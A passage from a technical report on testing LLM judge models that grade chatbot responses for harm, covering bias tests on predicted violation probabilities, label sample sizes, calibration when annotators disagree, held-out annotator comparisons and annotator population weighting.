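Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Eleven hazards and eight evaluated models, as in the MLCommons benchmark, make 88 combinations. At the 5% level, about four of them would show a significant bias even if every prediction were perfect.

One label per response is enough here, and is in fact the most efficient choice. If the evaluator labels n responses m times each, with a new annotator every time, the variance of the average residual is

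[Var(p − q) + average of p(1 − p)/m] / n.

More labels on the same responses reduce only the second term in the brackets, while more responses reduce both. For a fixed total of n × m labels, the variance is lowest when m is 1.

When a response has several labels, the evaluator should not treat them as independent, because they share the same p − q. Suppose q typically differs from p by 0.25 in either direction, p(1 − p) averages 0.07, and five people label each of 500 responses. The average residual then has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Treating the data as 2,500 independent labels gives 0.7 points, which would lead the evaluator to find bias too often.

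Labels from the same annotator are not independent either, and this usually matters more. Suppose again that annotators' rates on the ambiguous group typically differ from the population's by 0.30. If nine annotators produce 1,400 labels between them, the standard error is 2.1 points instead of 0.7, so the evaluator would probably miss a bias of 2 points.

A standard way to handle both problems is to calculate the variance of the average residual twice, first grouping the labels by response and then by annotator. The evaluator adds the two variances and subtracts the variance calculated with every label treated separately. With only nine annotators, the result is imprecise, so the confidence interval should extend further than the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side. Alternatively, the evaluator can limit the claim to those nine people. The differences between them are then part of the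 target, and 0.7 points is the right figure.

### How many labels the test needs

For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size b, the number of labels is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the residuals) / b².

These are the results for the judge model that predicts 0.50 for the ambiguous group, with one label per response and a different annotator each time:

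| Test | Variance of residuals | Bias to detect | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.072 | 0.02 | about 1,400 |
| Responses with a q of 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.10 | about 190 |
| Same group, as one of ten tests | 0.24 | 0.10 | about 320 |
| All responses, if the model predicted 0.45 instead | 0.071 | 0.01 | about 5,600 |

The test within the group needs fewer labels because all of the bias is there. Including the other 800 responses makes the average bias five times smaller, which alone would multiply the required number of labels by 25. The variance also falls, but this reduces the number only by a factor of about 3.3. The evaluator can find the group without knowing p because the judge model has already given every response a q.

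A random sample of 1,400 responses would contain about 280 from this group. With that sample, the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting the overall bias and a 93% chance of detecting the bias in this group, before any adjustment for multiple tests. Testing by band is therefore worthwhile even for someone who only wants the overall rate. If the evaluation has only 1,000 responses, the evaluator can generate more or have some of them labelled twice.

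Using fewer annotators raises these numbers. If each annotator labels 20 responses and annotators differ as much as assumed above, the overall test needs about 2,800 labels from about 140 people. Detecting a 2-point difference in bias between two evaluated models like this one would take about 5,700 labels in total, even with a new annotator for every label.

Testing for bias on well-defended models requires large samples because even a small bias matters. At a true violation rate of 1%, detecting an excess of half a percentage point takes about 3,100 labels if q barely distinguishes violations from other responses. A judge model that separates them well leaves less variance, so the test requires fewer labels.

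A test that finds no significant bias does not show that there is none. With 200 random labels, the 95% confidence interval for the overall bias in this example would extend 3.7 points either side of the estimate, so the rate could still be badly wrong. To show that the bias is small, an evaluator should choose a tolerance in advance and check that the whole interval falls within it. With a tolerance of 2 points and a 90% interval, an unbiased judge model has an 80% chance of passing if the evaluator collects about 1,500 labels.

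### Grouping by q rather than by the labels

Testing the predictions only on responses that annotators called harmful, or only on those where they disagreed, would make even a perfect judge model appear biased.

Suppose q equals p for every response in the invented evaluation. Among the responses that a random annotator labels "harmful", q averages 0.62, so the predictions look 38 points too low. Among the rest it averages 0.09, so they look 9 points too high. Both gaps appear even though the predictions are correct, because sorting by the label separates ambiguous responses that happened to be labeled "harmful" from those that weren't.

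Several labels per response reduce the problem without removing it. This is what an evaluator with five labels per response would see if q were perfect:

| "Harmful" labels out of five | Share of labels | Average of a perfect q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Some unanimous violations have a p of 0.90 or even 0.40 and were unanimous by luck, which makes the judge model seem too cautious about them. The same effect probably explains part of the poor scores that Bisharat and colleagues found on unanimous comments, since they identified those comments from the same five labels.

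Weather and economic forecasters know this problem well. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a perfect forecast and another that was always far too high. Over all observations, the perfect forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the exaggerated one 6.96. When they kept only the largest 5% of observations, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Similarly, a developer who tuned a judge model only on confirmed violations would get a model that overstates harm.

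Tichy recommends grouping cases by their prediction, because calibration means only that outcomes average q among cases where the forecast was q. The evaluator can also safely group by harm category, evaluated model or language, since these are known before anyone labels the response.

An evaluator who still wants to know how q performs on divisive responses can use separate annotators, grouping the responses by one annotator's (or panel's) label and computing the residuals from another's. A perfect q then has an average residual of zero in every group. The constant prediction of 0.184 fails this test, because when the first annotator says "harmful", the second agrees 62% of the time, 43 points more than predicted.

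This tests the fourth claim, not calibration, because the constant prediction is calibrated but fails the test. Johnson and colleagues use the same idea in training. Their model predicts two people's answers to the same question and can use the first answer when predicting the second. If the model already has the right distribution, the first answer doesn't help, so how much its prediction changes measures how much information about the distribution it lacked.

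### Error on individual responses

Testing the fourth claim requires a measure in which errors do not cancel, such as the squared distance (q − p)². The evaluator can't observe p and has to use ȳ, the average of m labels. The distance from q to ȳ has two parts:

q − ȳ = (q − p) + (p − ȳ).

The first part is fixed for a given response. The second has an average of zero and a variance of p(1 − p)/m, so the cross term disappears after squaring and averaging:

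E[(q − ȳ)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/m.

The last term, averaged over responses, is the sampling-noise floor. In the invented evaluation, it is 0.014 with five labels per response, 0.035 with two and 0.0007 with 100. The judge model that predicts 0.50 for the ambiguous group has a true squared error of 0.002. With five labels per response, its measured error would be 0.016, and nearly 90% of that would be noise. So evaluators cannot compare errors between studies that used different numbers of annotators without first subtracting the floor.

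Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, give an unbiased way to remove it. The average of ȳ(1 − ȳ) is slightly less than p(1 − p), by a factor of (m − 1)/m, so the corrected error for a response is

(q − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(m − 1).

This formula needs at least two labels per response because it divides by zero when m is 1. With two labels, it simplifies to the product of the two residuals, (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q). For the scam response with a q of 0.6, the product is 0.16 if both annotators say "harmful", 0.36 if neither does and −0.24 if they disagree. If p is also 0.6, the product averages exactly zero. Negative values are normal for individual responses, and only the average over many responses is meaningful.

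Mimori and colleagues checked the correction on simulated data, using the true probabilities as the predictions. The uncorrected error was still clearly above zero, while the corrected error was close to zero with only two labels per item.

Calibration error needs a similar correction. If a band contains 50 responses with one label each and a q of 0.5, the observed share of "harmful" labels will typically differ from 0.5 by 7 percentage points by chance. Summing the squared gaps over bands therefore makes any judge model look miscalibrated. The evaluator corrects for this by subtracting s²/(n − 1) from each band's squared gap, where n is the number of responses in the band and s² is the variance of their labels or label shares.

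A test based on pairs of labels for the same response detects some errors easily but needs thousands of pairs to detect others. Suppose a judge model predicts 0.5 for a group in which half the responses have a p of 0.2 and half have a p of 0.8. The residual test misses this error because the average residual is zero, but about 50 pairs would reveal it. If the prediction is still 0.5 but p is 0.40 throughout the group, the residual test needs about 190 labels, while the pair test needs nearly 5,000 pairs. An evaluator with the budget for both tests should run the residual test on many responses with one label each and collect second labels for some of them.

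Jiang and colleagues suggest studying individual items with fewer annotators by having each one give a score on a continuous scale. On a language inference dataset, two or three such scores per item ranked five classifiers in the same order as 100 ordinary labels. However, the average score doesn't estimate p. If every annotator thinks a response is 60% likely to violate the rubric, the average score is 0.6, but all of them would label it "harmful", so p would be 1. Scores could help compare judge models, but they can't show whether q is biased.

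### Why majority labels are the wrong reference

Many published calibration results use the majority label as the correct answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes no sense when people genuinely disagree, because even a perfect prediction of the share of annotators who chose each label would be scored as miscalibrated.

They demonstrated the problem on about 1,500 language inference items with 100 labels each. Their "oracle" outputs the exact share of annotators who chose each label. Its most likely label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is about 75%. The usual measure of calibration error compares those two figures and gives the oracle an error of 0.25. A RoBERTa classifier, which was not given the shares, had an error of 0.14 and so appeared better calibrated.

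The dataset exaggerates the effect because its creators selected items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In the invented harm evaluation, a perfect q would have a calibration error of 0.10 against majority labels. That error is still large enough to mislead, because a judge model that rounded every prediction to the majority verdict would have an error of zero.

Kohli found the same reversal between two models, one trained on majority labels and the other on the share of annotators who chose each label. The majority-label model had the lower calibration error when measured against majority labels (0.036 versus 0.098), but the higher error when measured against the annotators' shares (0.090 versus 0.031).

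Majority labels can test a model's confidence that its answer is correct, but not its estimate of the share of annotators who choose each label. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) also draws this distinction.

Baan and colleagues propose measuring the total variation distance between the predicted and annotated distributions for each item. For a yes-or-no label, this is the absolute difference between q and p. Temperature scaling improved RoBERTa much less by this measure than by calibration error against majority labels. The calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of very large errors, but also the number of predictions that were almost exactly right.

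The proposal makes two changes. Replacing the majority label with a random annotator's label fixes the problem with the oracle by itself, because the oracle is then calibrated. The other change, measuring the error on each item, is a stricter requirement that an evaluator who only needs a violation rate can skip.

The absolute difference also works badly with few labels. Baan and colleagues call their measure a proper scoring rule, and it is lowest at q = p when the evaluator knows p, but not when ȳ comes from five labels. If p is 0.1, all five annotators will say "not harmful" 59% of the time. Predicting 0 then gives an average error of 0.100, while the correct prediction of 0.1 gives 0.118. The distortion is small with 100 labels per item, as in their study, but with five labels the corrected squared error is safer.

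Baan and colleagues also drew 20 of each item's 100 labels and treated their average as a prediction, to show what a realistic target looks like. Its errors were much smaller than RoBERTa's, with or without temperature scaling. The comparison slightly favors the 20 labels because they are among the 100 used to score them, but that advantage is far too small to explain the gap.

### Scores for the whole distribution

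Researchers use many other measures to compare a predicted distribution with people's labels. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compares six of them: two based on majority labels, "soft" versions of those two, one based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, and entropy correlation. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the labels, so the correlation is high when the model is most uncertain about the items that divide people most.

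Soft accuracy, one of the soft measures, takes the smaller of the predicted and actual shares for each label and adds them up. For a yes-or-no label it equals 1 − |q − p|, or 1 minus Baan and colleagues' distance. A soft accuracy of 0.7 means the model placed 70% of the distribution correctly.

The score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence is never lower than soft accuracy and can be much higher. If annotators are evenly split and the model predicts 0.2, soft accuracy is 0.7 but the Jensen–Shannon score is above 0.9. Since the maximum is 1, a reader could easily mistake a poor prediction for a good one.

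To find out which measures match expert opinion, Kurniawan and colleagues asked 18 lawyers to compare predictions about which areas of law applied to written descriptions of legal problems. The predictions came from models trained in 13 ways. The lawyers saw two predictions at a time and chose the more accurate one, making about 1,200 choices in all. The table shows how strongly each measure's scores correlated with the lawyers' preferences. Soft micro F1 adapts soft accuracy to tasks where several labels can apply at once.

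| Measure | RoBERTa models | LLaMA models |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 (majority labels) | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Jensen–Shannon score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both the soft measure and the Jensen–Shannon score, with more weight on the soft measure because it is easier to interpret. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each correlation is based on at most 13 training methods, none of the LLaMA correlations was statistically significant, and for RoBERTa the majority-label measure did about as well as its soft version. The lawyers also judged which prediction they thought was more accurate, not which was closer to the spread of opinion among lawyers.

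None of these measures can replace the residual test, because they ignore the direction of the error. The judge model that predicts 0.50 for the ambiguous group has a soft accuracy of 0.98 against p. If it instead predicted 0.50 for half of that group and 0.30 for the other half, its soft accuracy would still be 0.98, but its estimate of the violation rate would be exact.

The measured distance between predicted and annotator distributions can also fall a great deal without the model learning anything about individual items. In *Capturing Label Distribution* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021), temperature scaling alone halved the KL divergence on one language inference dataset, from 0.55 to 0.28. It did so by making the model less confident about every item, including those on which annotators agreed.

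Kohli separated the two kinds of improvement by splitting the Brier score into calibration error and resolution, which Resin calls discrimination. Training on majority labels smoothed by moving a fixed part of the target to the other labels lowered calibration error from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution, from 0.160 to 0.161. Training on real label shares improved calibration error to 0.005 and resolution to 0.171. An evaluator who wants to use q to find ambiguous responses should therefore check resolution as well as the total score.

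### How many annotators each measure needs

Kohli also tested how many annotators per item a model needs to learn from, and found that the number depends on the measure. The language inference models were trained on between 3 and 100 labels per item. A second, exploratory experiment used DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. The figures show the share of the total improvement over majority-label training that the models achieved with each number of annotators.

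| Annotators per training item | Inference, KL divergence | Inference, entropy correlation | Safety, KL divergence | Safety, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Three annotators per item were enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, which depends heavily on the share of the most common label. Learning which items divide people took 20 to 50 annotators per item. The safety experiment, which is the closest to harm grading, shows the same pattern. But 83.5% of its conversations were unsafe by majority vote, whereas most responses in a typical harm evaluation are harmless, so the exact percentages may not apply to such an evaluation.

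These figures apply to training, not to the number of annotators needed for a test. Kohli reduced only the training labels and always scored the models against the full set of annotators. The number of items also stayed the same, so the experiment does not show whether a fixed budget is better spent on more items or on more labels for each.

Kohli also found that, on the inference items, the entropy of three randomly chosen labels had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten labels and 0.85 with 20. An evaluator with three labels per response would therefore measure a correlation of only about 0.44 even for a model that perfectly predicted the disagreement among 100 annotators. The numbers may differ for a yes-or-no label, but a low entropy correlation against a few annotators is weak evidence against a judge model. To test whether the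 model can find the divisive responses, an evaluator should have 20 or more people label each response in a small random sample.

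## Comparing the model with a held-out annotator

A judge model can be as good as an annotator and still give a biased violation rate, because it is allowed as much error as the annotator makes. In the invented evaluation, this is true of the model that predicts 0.50 for the ambiguous group. Predicting 0.184 for every item gives an unbiased rate but is worse than an annotator. The residual test detects bias, but testing whether a model is as good as an annotator requires a direct comparison, and a badly designed comparison can easily favour the model.

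### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes the best-known procedure. Several annotators label the same sample, and the test measures whether the model matches the group better than the group's own members do.

The evaluator leaves out one annotator, j, and scores both that annotator and the model against the remaining ones. For verdicts, the score is the share of remaining annotators who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is

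S = −√(average of (f − h_k)² over the remaining annotators k),

where f is the model's rating and h_k is annotator k's.

On each response, whichever of the model and the held-out annotator scores higher gets a point, and both get one if they tie. Suppose the judge model labels the scam response "harmful", as three of the five annotators did. If the evaluator holds out an annotator who chose "not harmful", the other four are split three to one, so the model scores 0.75 and the annotator 0.25. If the held-out annotator chose "harmful", the two tie.

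Averaging the points over all responses gives two rates, one for the model and one for annotator j. Because a model is cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues let its rate fall short by an allowance, ε. The test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n),

where d̄ is the annotator's rate minus the model's, s is the standard deviation of the difference in points, and n is the number of responses. If t is far enough below zero, the model has beaten annotator j.

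The evaluator repeats this for every annotator and corrects for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5% even when the tests depend on each other. The tests are dependent here because each annotator's score depends on the others' labels. The model passes if it beats at least half the annotators. To compare judge models, Calderon and colleagues average each model's rate over all the annotators and call the result the average advantage probability.

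They recommend at least three annotators, since with two the test only shows which person the model resembles more. The t-test needs 30 or more responses, and 50 to 100 are usually enough. As a rule of thumb, ε is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The models they examined failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05 and passed on almost every one when it was above 0.3.

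The main experiments used six models from 2024, with no worked examples in the prompt. None of the datasets contains harm labels, although in one, experts rated chatbot replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support.

| Task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
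| Better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
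| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

With four worked examples in the prompt, two models also passed on summaries, so the conversation task was the only one that no model passed. GPT-4o's average advantage probability on that task was 0.77, but it beat none of the three experts. The probability is high partly because ties count in the model's favour.

An overall pass can hide failures on individual criteria. The experts judged the replies to teenagers on ten criteria. Every model did well on sensitivity, but only one or two passed each of five other criteria, and none passed the remaining four. A harm evaluator using the MLCommons rubric should therefore test Legitimization and Enablement separately.

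### Passing with the wrong violation rate

When most responses have the same label, the allowance can let a model pass even if it can't tell responses apart. Experts gave summaries the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral-7B passed because it also gave mostly top marks. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that gave only top marks would pass too.

Harm evaluations are imbalanced in the same way. Suppose three annotators label 100 responses from the invented evaluation, and a judge model labels every response "not harmful". On average, a held-out annotator matches the other two better than the model does on 8.6% of responses, and the model matches them better on 4.3%. The rest are ties. The difference of 4.3 points is far below the 20 points allowed for experts, so this useless model would almost certainly pass.

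A second judge model labels all the refusals and plain violations correctly but labels every ambiguous response "harmful". The annotator does better on 4.3% of responses and the model on 4.1%, so the model would usually pass even with an ε of 0.1. The true violation rate is 18.4%, but the first model's labels give a rate of 0% and the second's give 30%.

Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the responses so that the ones the remaining annotators call harmful have the same total weight as the rest. The annotator's lead over the model that never finds harm then grows from 4 points to about 21, and the model fails. The weighting doesn't solve the problem of bias, because a model can do well on both kinds of response and still consistently lean in one direction on close calls.

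Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass. In simulations, a model that made fewer errors than the annotators could pass without any allowance. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and, if agreement was low, to use a small ε and more responses.

### Scoring a predicted distribution in the test

To enter q in the test, an evaluator can code "harmful" as 1 and "not harmful" as 0 and use the score for numerical ratings. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under this score predicts the average of the annotators' labels on each response. Under the score for verdicts, the best model predicts the majority label. The proof for ratings uses the fact that the average of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance to them, so no single annotator's label can be closer to the rest.

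The test is less suited to predicted distributions than the theorem seems to imply, because the theorem is about the average of this particular panel's labels, which can't be known in advance. Even a model whose q always equals p would fail. On a refusal with a p of 0.02, five annotators will all choose "not harmful" 90% of the time. The held-out annotator's 0 then matches the others exactly, while a q of 0.02 is slightly off. The test counts this as a full loss, just as it would if q were 0.45. Across the invented evaluation, the held-out annotator would beat a perfect q on 72% of responses.

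The problem comes from counting wins without regard to their size. An evaluator can instead compute the average squared distance to the remaining annotators' labels for both q and the held-out annotator, then test the difference. A perfect q then beats the annotator by an average of 0.071. A report should state this change from the published test. Rounding q to a verdict keeps the published test, but then it tests only the verdict.

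### Pooled labels are an easier target

Many studies measure how well the judge model agrees with the majority or median of people's labels, then compare that with how well people agree with each other, without holding out an annotator. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this comparison is unfair.

If 80% of annotators would call a response harmful, two random annotators will agree on it 68% of the time. One random annotator will agree with the majority of five others about 77% of the time, because taking the majority removes much of the noise in individual labels. A judge model that behaved exactly like one more annotator would therefore appear to beat people by more than 8 points if it were scored against the majority while people were scored against each other.

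*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* measures this effect. In its replications of political-science studies, replacing three people's individual labels with their majority label raised the models' average agreement by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, even though the models' outputs had not changed.

The unfair comparison still appears in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which scores its judge models against labels aggregated from five experts and finds kappas of 0.77 to 0.84. It calls this comparable to human agreement because the values fall within the range for pairs of experts, but each expert might also have scored higher against an aggregate than against another expert.

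*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) is closer to harm grading and makes a fairer comparison. Its judge model, which looks for violations of a rubric, agreed with individual annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90 comparisons (kappa 0.76). These samples are so small that the model could be somewhat better or clearly worse than a person. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) also compares kappas, using 1,994 items with three annotations each. People averaged 0.801, and the study placed 27 of 54 judge models in its top tier. It still counted a model with a kappa of 0.753 as "human-like", so the label includes models that agree noticeably less than people do.

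### The matched human baseline

He and colleagues leave out each annotator in turn and measure that person's agreement with the median of the others. This matched human baseline gives people nearly the same easy target as the model. As a second check, they treat the judge model as an extra annotator and average its agreement with each person individually.

They applied both to three software-engineering benchmarks, so the evidence comes from a related task. Three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six rated each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on a change to the code), and nine students rated the readability of each of 124 code snippets. The judge models were the ones that did best in the original studies. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

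| Criterion | People with each other | Held-out person with the others' median | Judge model with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of summaries, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Content of summaries, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the usual comparison, between the first and last columns of figures, the judge model is ahead of people on readability and on why the code changed. Against the matched baseline, people lead on every criterion, although their lead on readability is not statistically significant. The baseline works poorly with three annotators because the median of two ratings is hardly less noisy than a single rating.

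Newer judge models did not change the overall result. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several model-generated ratings, and none of the five beat the original judge model on more than four of the nine combinations of criterion and programming language. They reused the prompts written for the older models, which may have lowered the newer models' scores. On readability, both combined systems scored above the matched baseline (0.52 and 0.46, against 0.40), and one was significantly ahead in a stricter check. But people barely agreed about readability, so it is easy to score above one person on it.

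### Selecting contested items creates an advantage

Evaluators want to know how a judge model does on the responses that divide people. If they select the responses on which two annotators disagreed, those annotators agree with each other 0% of the time by construction. Any other grader that gives a verdict, even by flipping a coin, agrees with exactly one of them on each response, so its average agreement with the two is 50%. The grader appears far better than the annotators only because the evaluator chose the responses using the annotators' labels and not the grader's.

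On the code summaries whose content annotators disagreed about most, agreement among the annotators was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The model's lead was 0.43 in both languages, and the matched baseline did not remove it because the summaries were chosen using the same ratings that were used to measure agreement.

To measure the selection effect, He and colleagues held out one annotator, used the other two to decide which summaries were contested, and scored the held-out annotator exactly as they had scored the judge model, GPT-4-turbo. The held-out annotator also appeared to beat the other two, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and against the same two annotators, GPT-4-turbo's apparently superhuman lead was smaller, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

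The commit messages had six annotators, enough to separate selection from scoring. In this split-panel control, three annotators decide which items are contested, and the other three provide the labels for scoring both the model and a held-out person. The results are averaged over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. On contested messages about why the code changed, GPT-4 led people by 0.24 in the usual comparison. The lead fell to 0.06 against the matched baseline and to 0.03 with the split panel, neither distinguishable from zero. GPT-4 still had a small but significant lead of 0.07 in agreement with individual annotators, though the same ratings were used to select the messages.

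Testing only on unanimous items favours people if the held-out person's rating helped select those items. If an evaluator keeps only the commit messages that all six people rated the same, human agreement is 1.00 by construction. When the held-out person's rating was not used in the selection, human agreement was 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse than people on these messages. On readability, the same correction reduced people's lead on high-agreement snippets from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

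### A single score that gives contested items little weight

For ranking judge models, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for random ratings and 1 for agreement at the human level. For each item, C is the average distance between two people's ratings, D is the average distance between the model's rating and a person's, and R is the average distance between a person's rating and one drawn at random from all the ratings in the benchmark. The score is

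Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C), with w = max(0, R − C).

The weight w is large where people agree much more than chance would predict. On the criterion about why the code changed, contested messages made up half the items but received 17% of the weight. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on this criterion and 0.75 on the one about what changed.

This makes sense for ranking verdicts but not for testing a predicted distribution. If 18.4% of all labels in a harm evaluation are "harmful", the scam response has a C of 0.60 and an R of 0.56, so its weight is zero. The score would therefore exclude the responses on which q matters most. It also uses absolute distance, which rewards a model for rounding its probabilities to 0 or 1.

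### Texts that divide people and models

In its political-science replications, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* instead examines where models and people disagree. A text counts as clear if two of the three doctoral students agree on its label and ambiguous if they disagree, and the researchers score each model against the third student's label. They repeat this with each student held out and average the results.

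In the seven studies with higher human reliability, the 13 models agreed with the held-out student on 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, they agreed on 81% and 65%. The models' apparent errors were therefore more common on texts that divide people. Across all texts in the more reliable studies, the students' alpha with each other averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the students. In the less reliable studies, the students' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

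Much of the drop on ambiguous texts would happen with any grader. A judge model that always gave the majority verdict of a very large panel would match a new annotator on 98% of the refusals in the invented evaluation but only 60% of the ambiguous responses. The drop shows that disagreement with one person's label is weak evidence of a model error on such texts, but it doesn't show that the texts were difficult for the models. The 66% can't be compared with a human figure either, because a held-out student agrees with exactly one of two students who disagree, so the human figure is 50% by construction.

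Disagreement among the models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a noisy human target. In the more reliable studies, two randomly drawn model verdicts differed 7.5% of the time on texts where the students were unanimous and 25% of the time on texts where they were split. The other studies gave nearly the same figures. When the researchers reworded the prompt in 64 ways, six of the seven models also changed their labels more often on texts that had divided the students.

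### Shared ambiguity or shared error

The paper attributes this pattern to ambiguity in the texts and codebooks. Its strongest support comes from five political scientists who labelled texts from two of the studies. For each study, they labelled ten texts on which the models agreed most and ten on which the models agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Selecting on the specialists' own disagreement can't explain this drop, because the texts were selected using the models' labels. If the texts in the second set had clear answers that only an expert could find, the specialists should have agreed on them more often.

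Rewriting one vague codebook also raised the students' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64. But the students were the paper's authors, who had written the new rules and had already labelled the same texts. In a cleaner test, the researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to the old or new codebook. Workers using the new one disagreed with each other less, but they did not agree significantly more with the students.

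The models and the annotators could still be making the same mistakes. A text can have a right answer and still divide people because it is long, tedious or easy to misread, and longer texts did divide the students more. If models make mistakes on the same texts, the result looks like shared ambiguity. The design also cannot detect errors that everyone makes, because it counts a text as "clear" when two people agreed on it, whether or not they were right. In a harm evaluation, a judge model and annotators without biology training might both pass a dangerous protocol, and the model would then match the annotators perfectly.

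Agreement rates alone cannot show whether annotators are split because of error or because their judgments really differ. To find out, an evaluator can take a sample of the responses that divided annotators, give new annotators the missing information (a decoded text, a specialist's explanation, the other side's argument) and have them label the responses. If the new annotators converge, the original split was mostly error, but if they remain divided, p describes a real difference in judgment.

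*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting bounds when some responses remain ambiguous, counting all of those responses first as negative and then as positive. In the invented evaluation, this gives a violation rate between 10% and 30%. The bounds don't require deciding whose reading is right, but they are much less precise than the 18.4% average of p, which treats each annotator's reading as part of the answer.

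### What a pass allows an evaluator to do

If the judge model passes a well-designed test, it can serve as one more annotator for the same rubric and for responses like those in the sample. For example, it could provide a second label on responses that one person has already graded, or replace a panel member who has left.

The test doesn't show whether the model can replace the whole panel, because it compares the model only with individual annotators, whose errors partly cancel when they share the work. An evaluator who wants to use the model to estimate a violation rate must therefore also test it for bias.

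A pass may also provide very little evidence about how well the judge model recognises violations. With a well-defended model, 100 random responses may include only one violation, so the test will mostly measure whether the judge model recognises refusals. The evaluator can add responses that have a high q or that independent annotators flagged, and report them separately.

On contested responses, He and colleagues recommend keeping human review. They found that the judge models' apparent advantages on these responses were not evidence of better judgment, but their results don't show that the models are worse than people. They tested single ratings and leave judge models that predict the whole distribution of human ratings to future work.

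## Which people and which questions the distribution describes

A judge model that is unbiased for its test annotators can still mispredict other people's labels, or the same annotators' answers to a differently worded question. An evaluator therefore has to state which population and which question the predicted distribution describes.

### One response and two populations

Suppose a chatbot repeats a stereotype about an Indian caste. Among American annotators, 20% would label the response "harmful", and among Indian annotators 70% would. For a population made up of several groups,

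p = Σ_g w_g p_g,

where w_g is group g's share of the population and p_g is the share of that group who would choose "harmful". In a population that is half American and half Indian, p is 0.45. Among the users of a service that is 90% American and 10% Indian, it is 0.25. A q of 0.45 is exactly right for the first population and 20 points too high for the second, and no number of labels from the first would reveal the error.

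Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, compare recruiting annotators to running a survey. They recommend defining the target population, filling quotas for each group, and recording annotators' backgrounds so researchers can reweight the labels. They also cite an analysis showing that, after 2022, developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell which population a published violation rate describes.

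Reweighted estimates are less precise when the panel is lopsided. Suppose the evaluator wants to describe a population that is half American and half Indian, but has 45 American annotators and five Indian ones. The reweighted estimate for the caste response has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with 6 for a panel with 25 from each country. Reweighting also can't supply the views of a group with no annotators on the panel.

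### Safety ratings in DICES

DICES, the set of safety ratings behind several of the studies above, shows how much the choice of people matters in practice. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, started from conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters then judged the chatbot's last reply. The dataset has two parts:

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
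|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123 | 173 |
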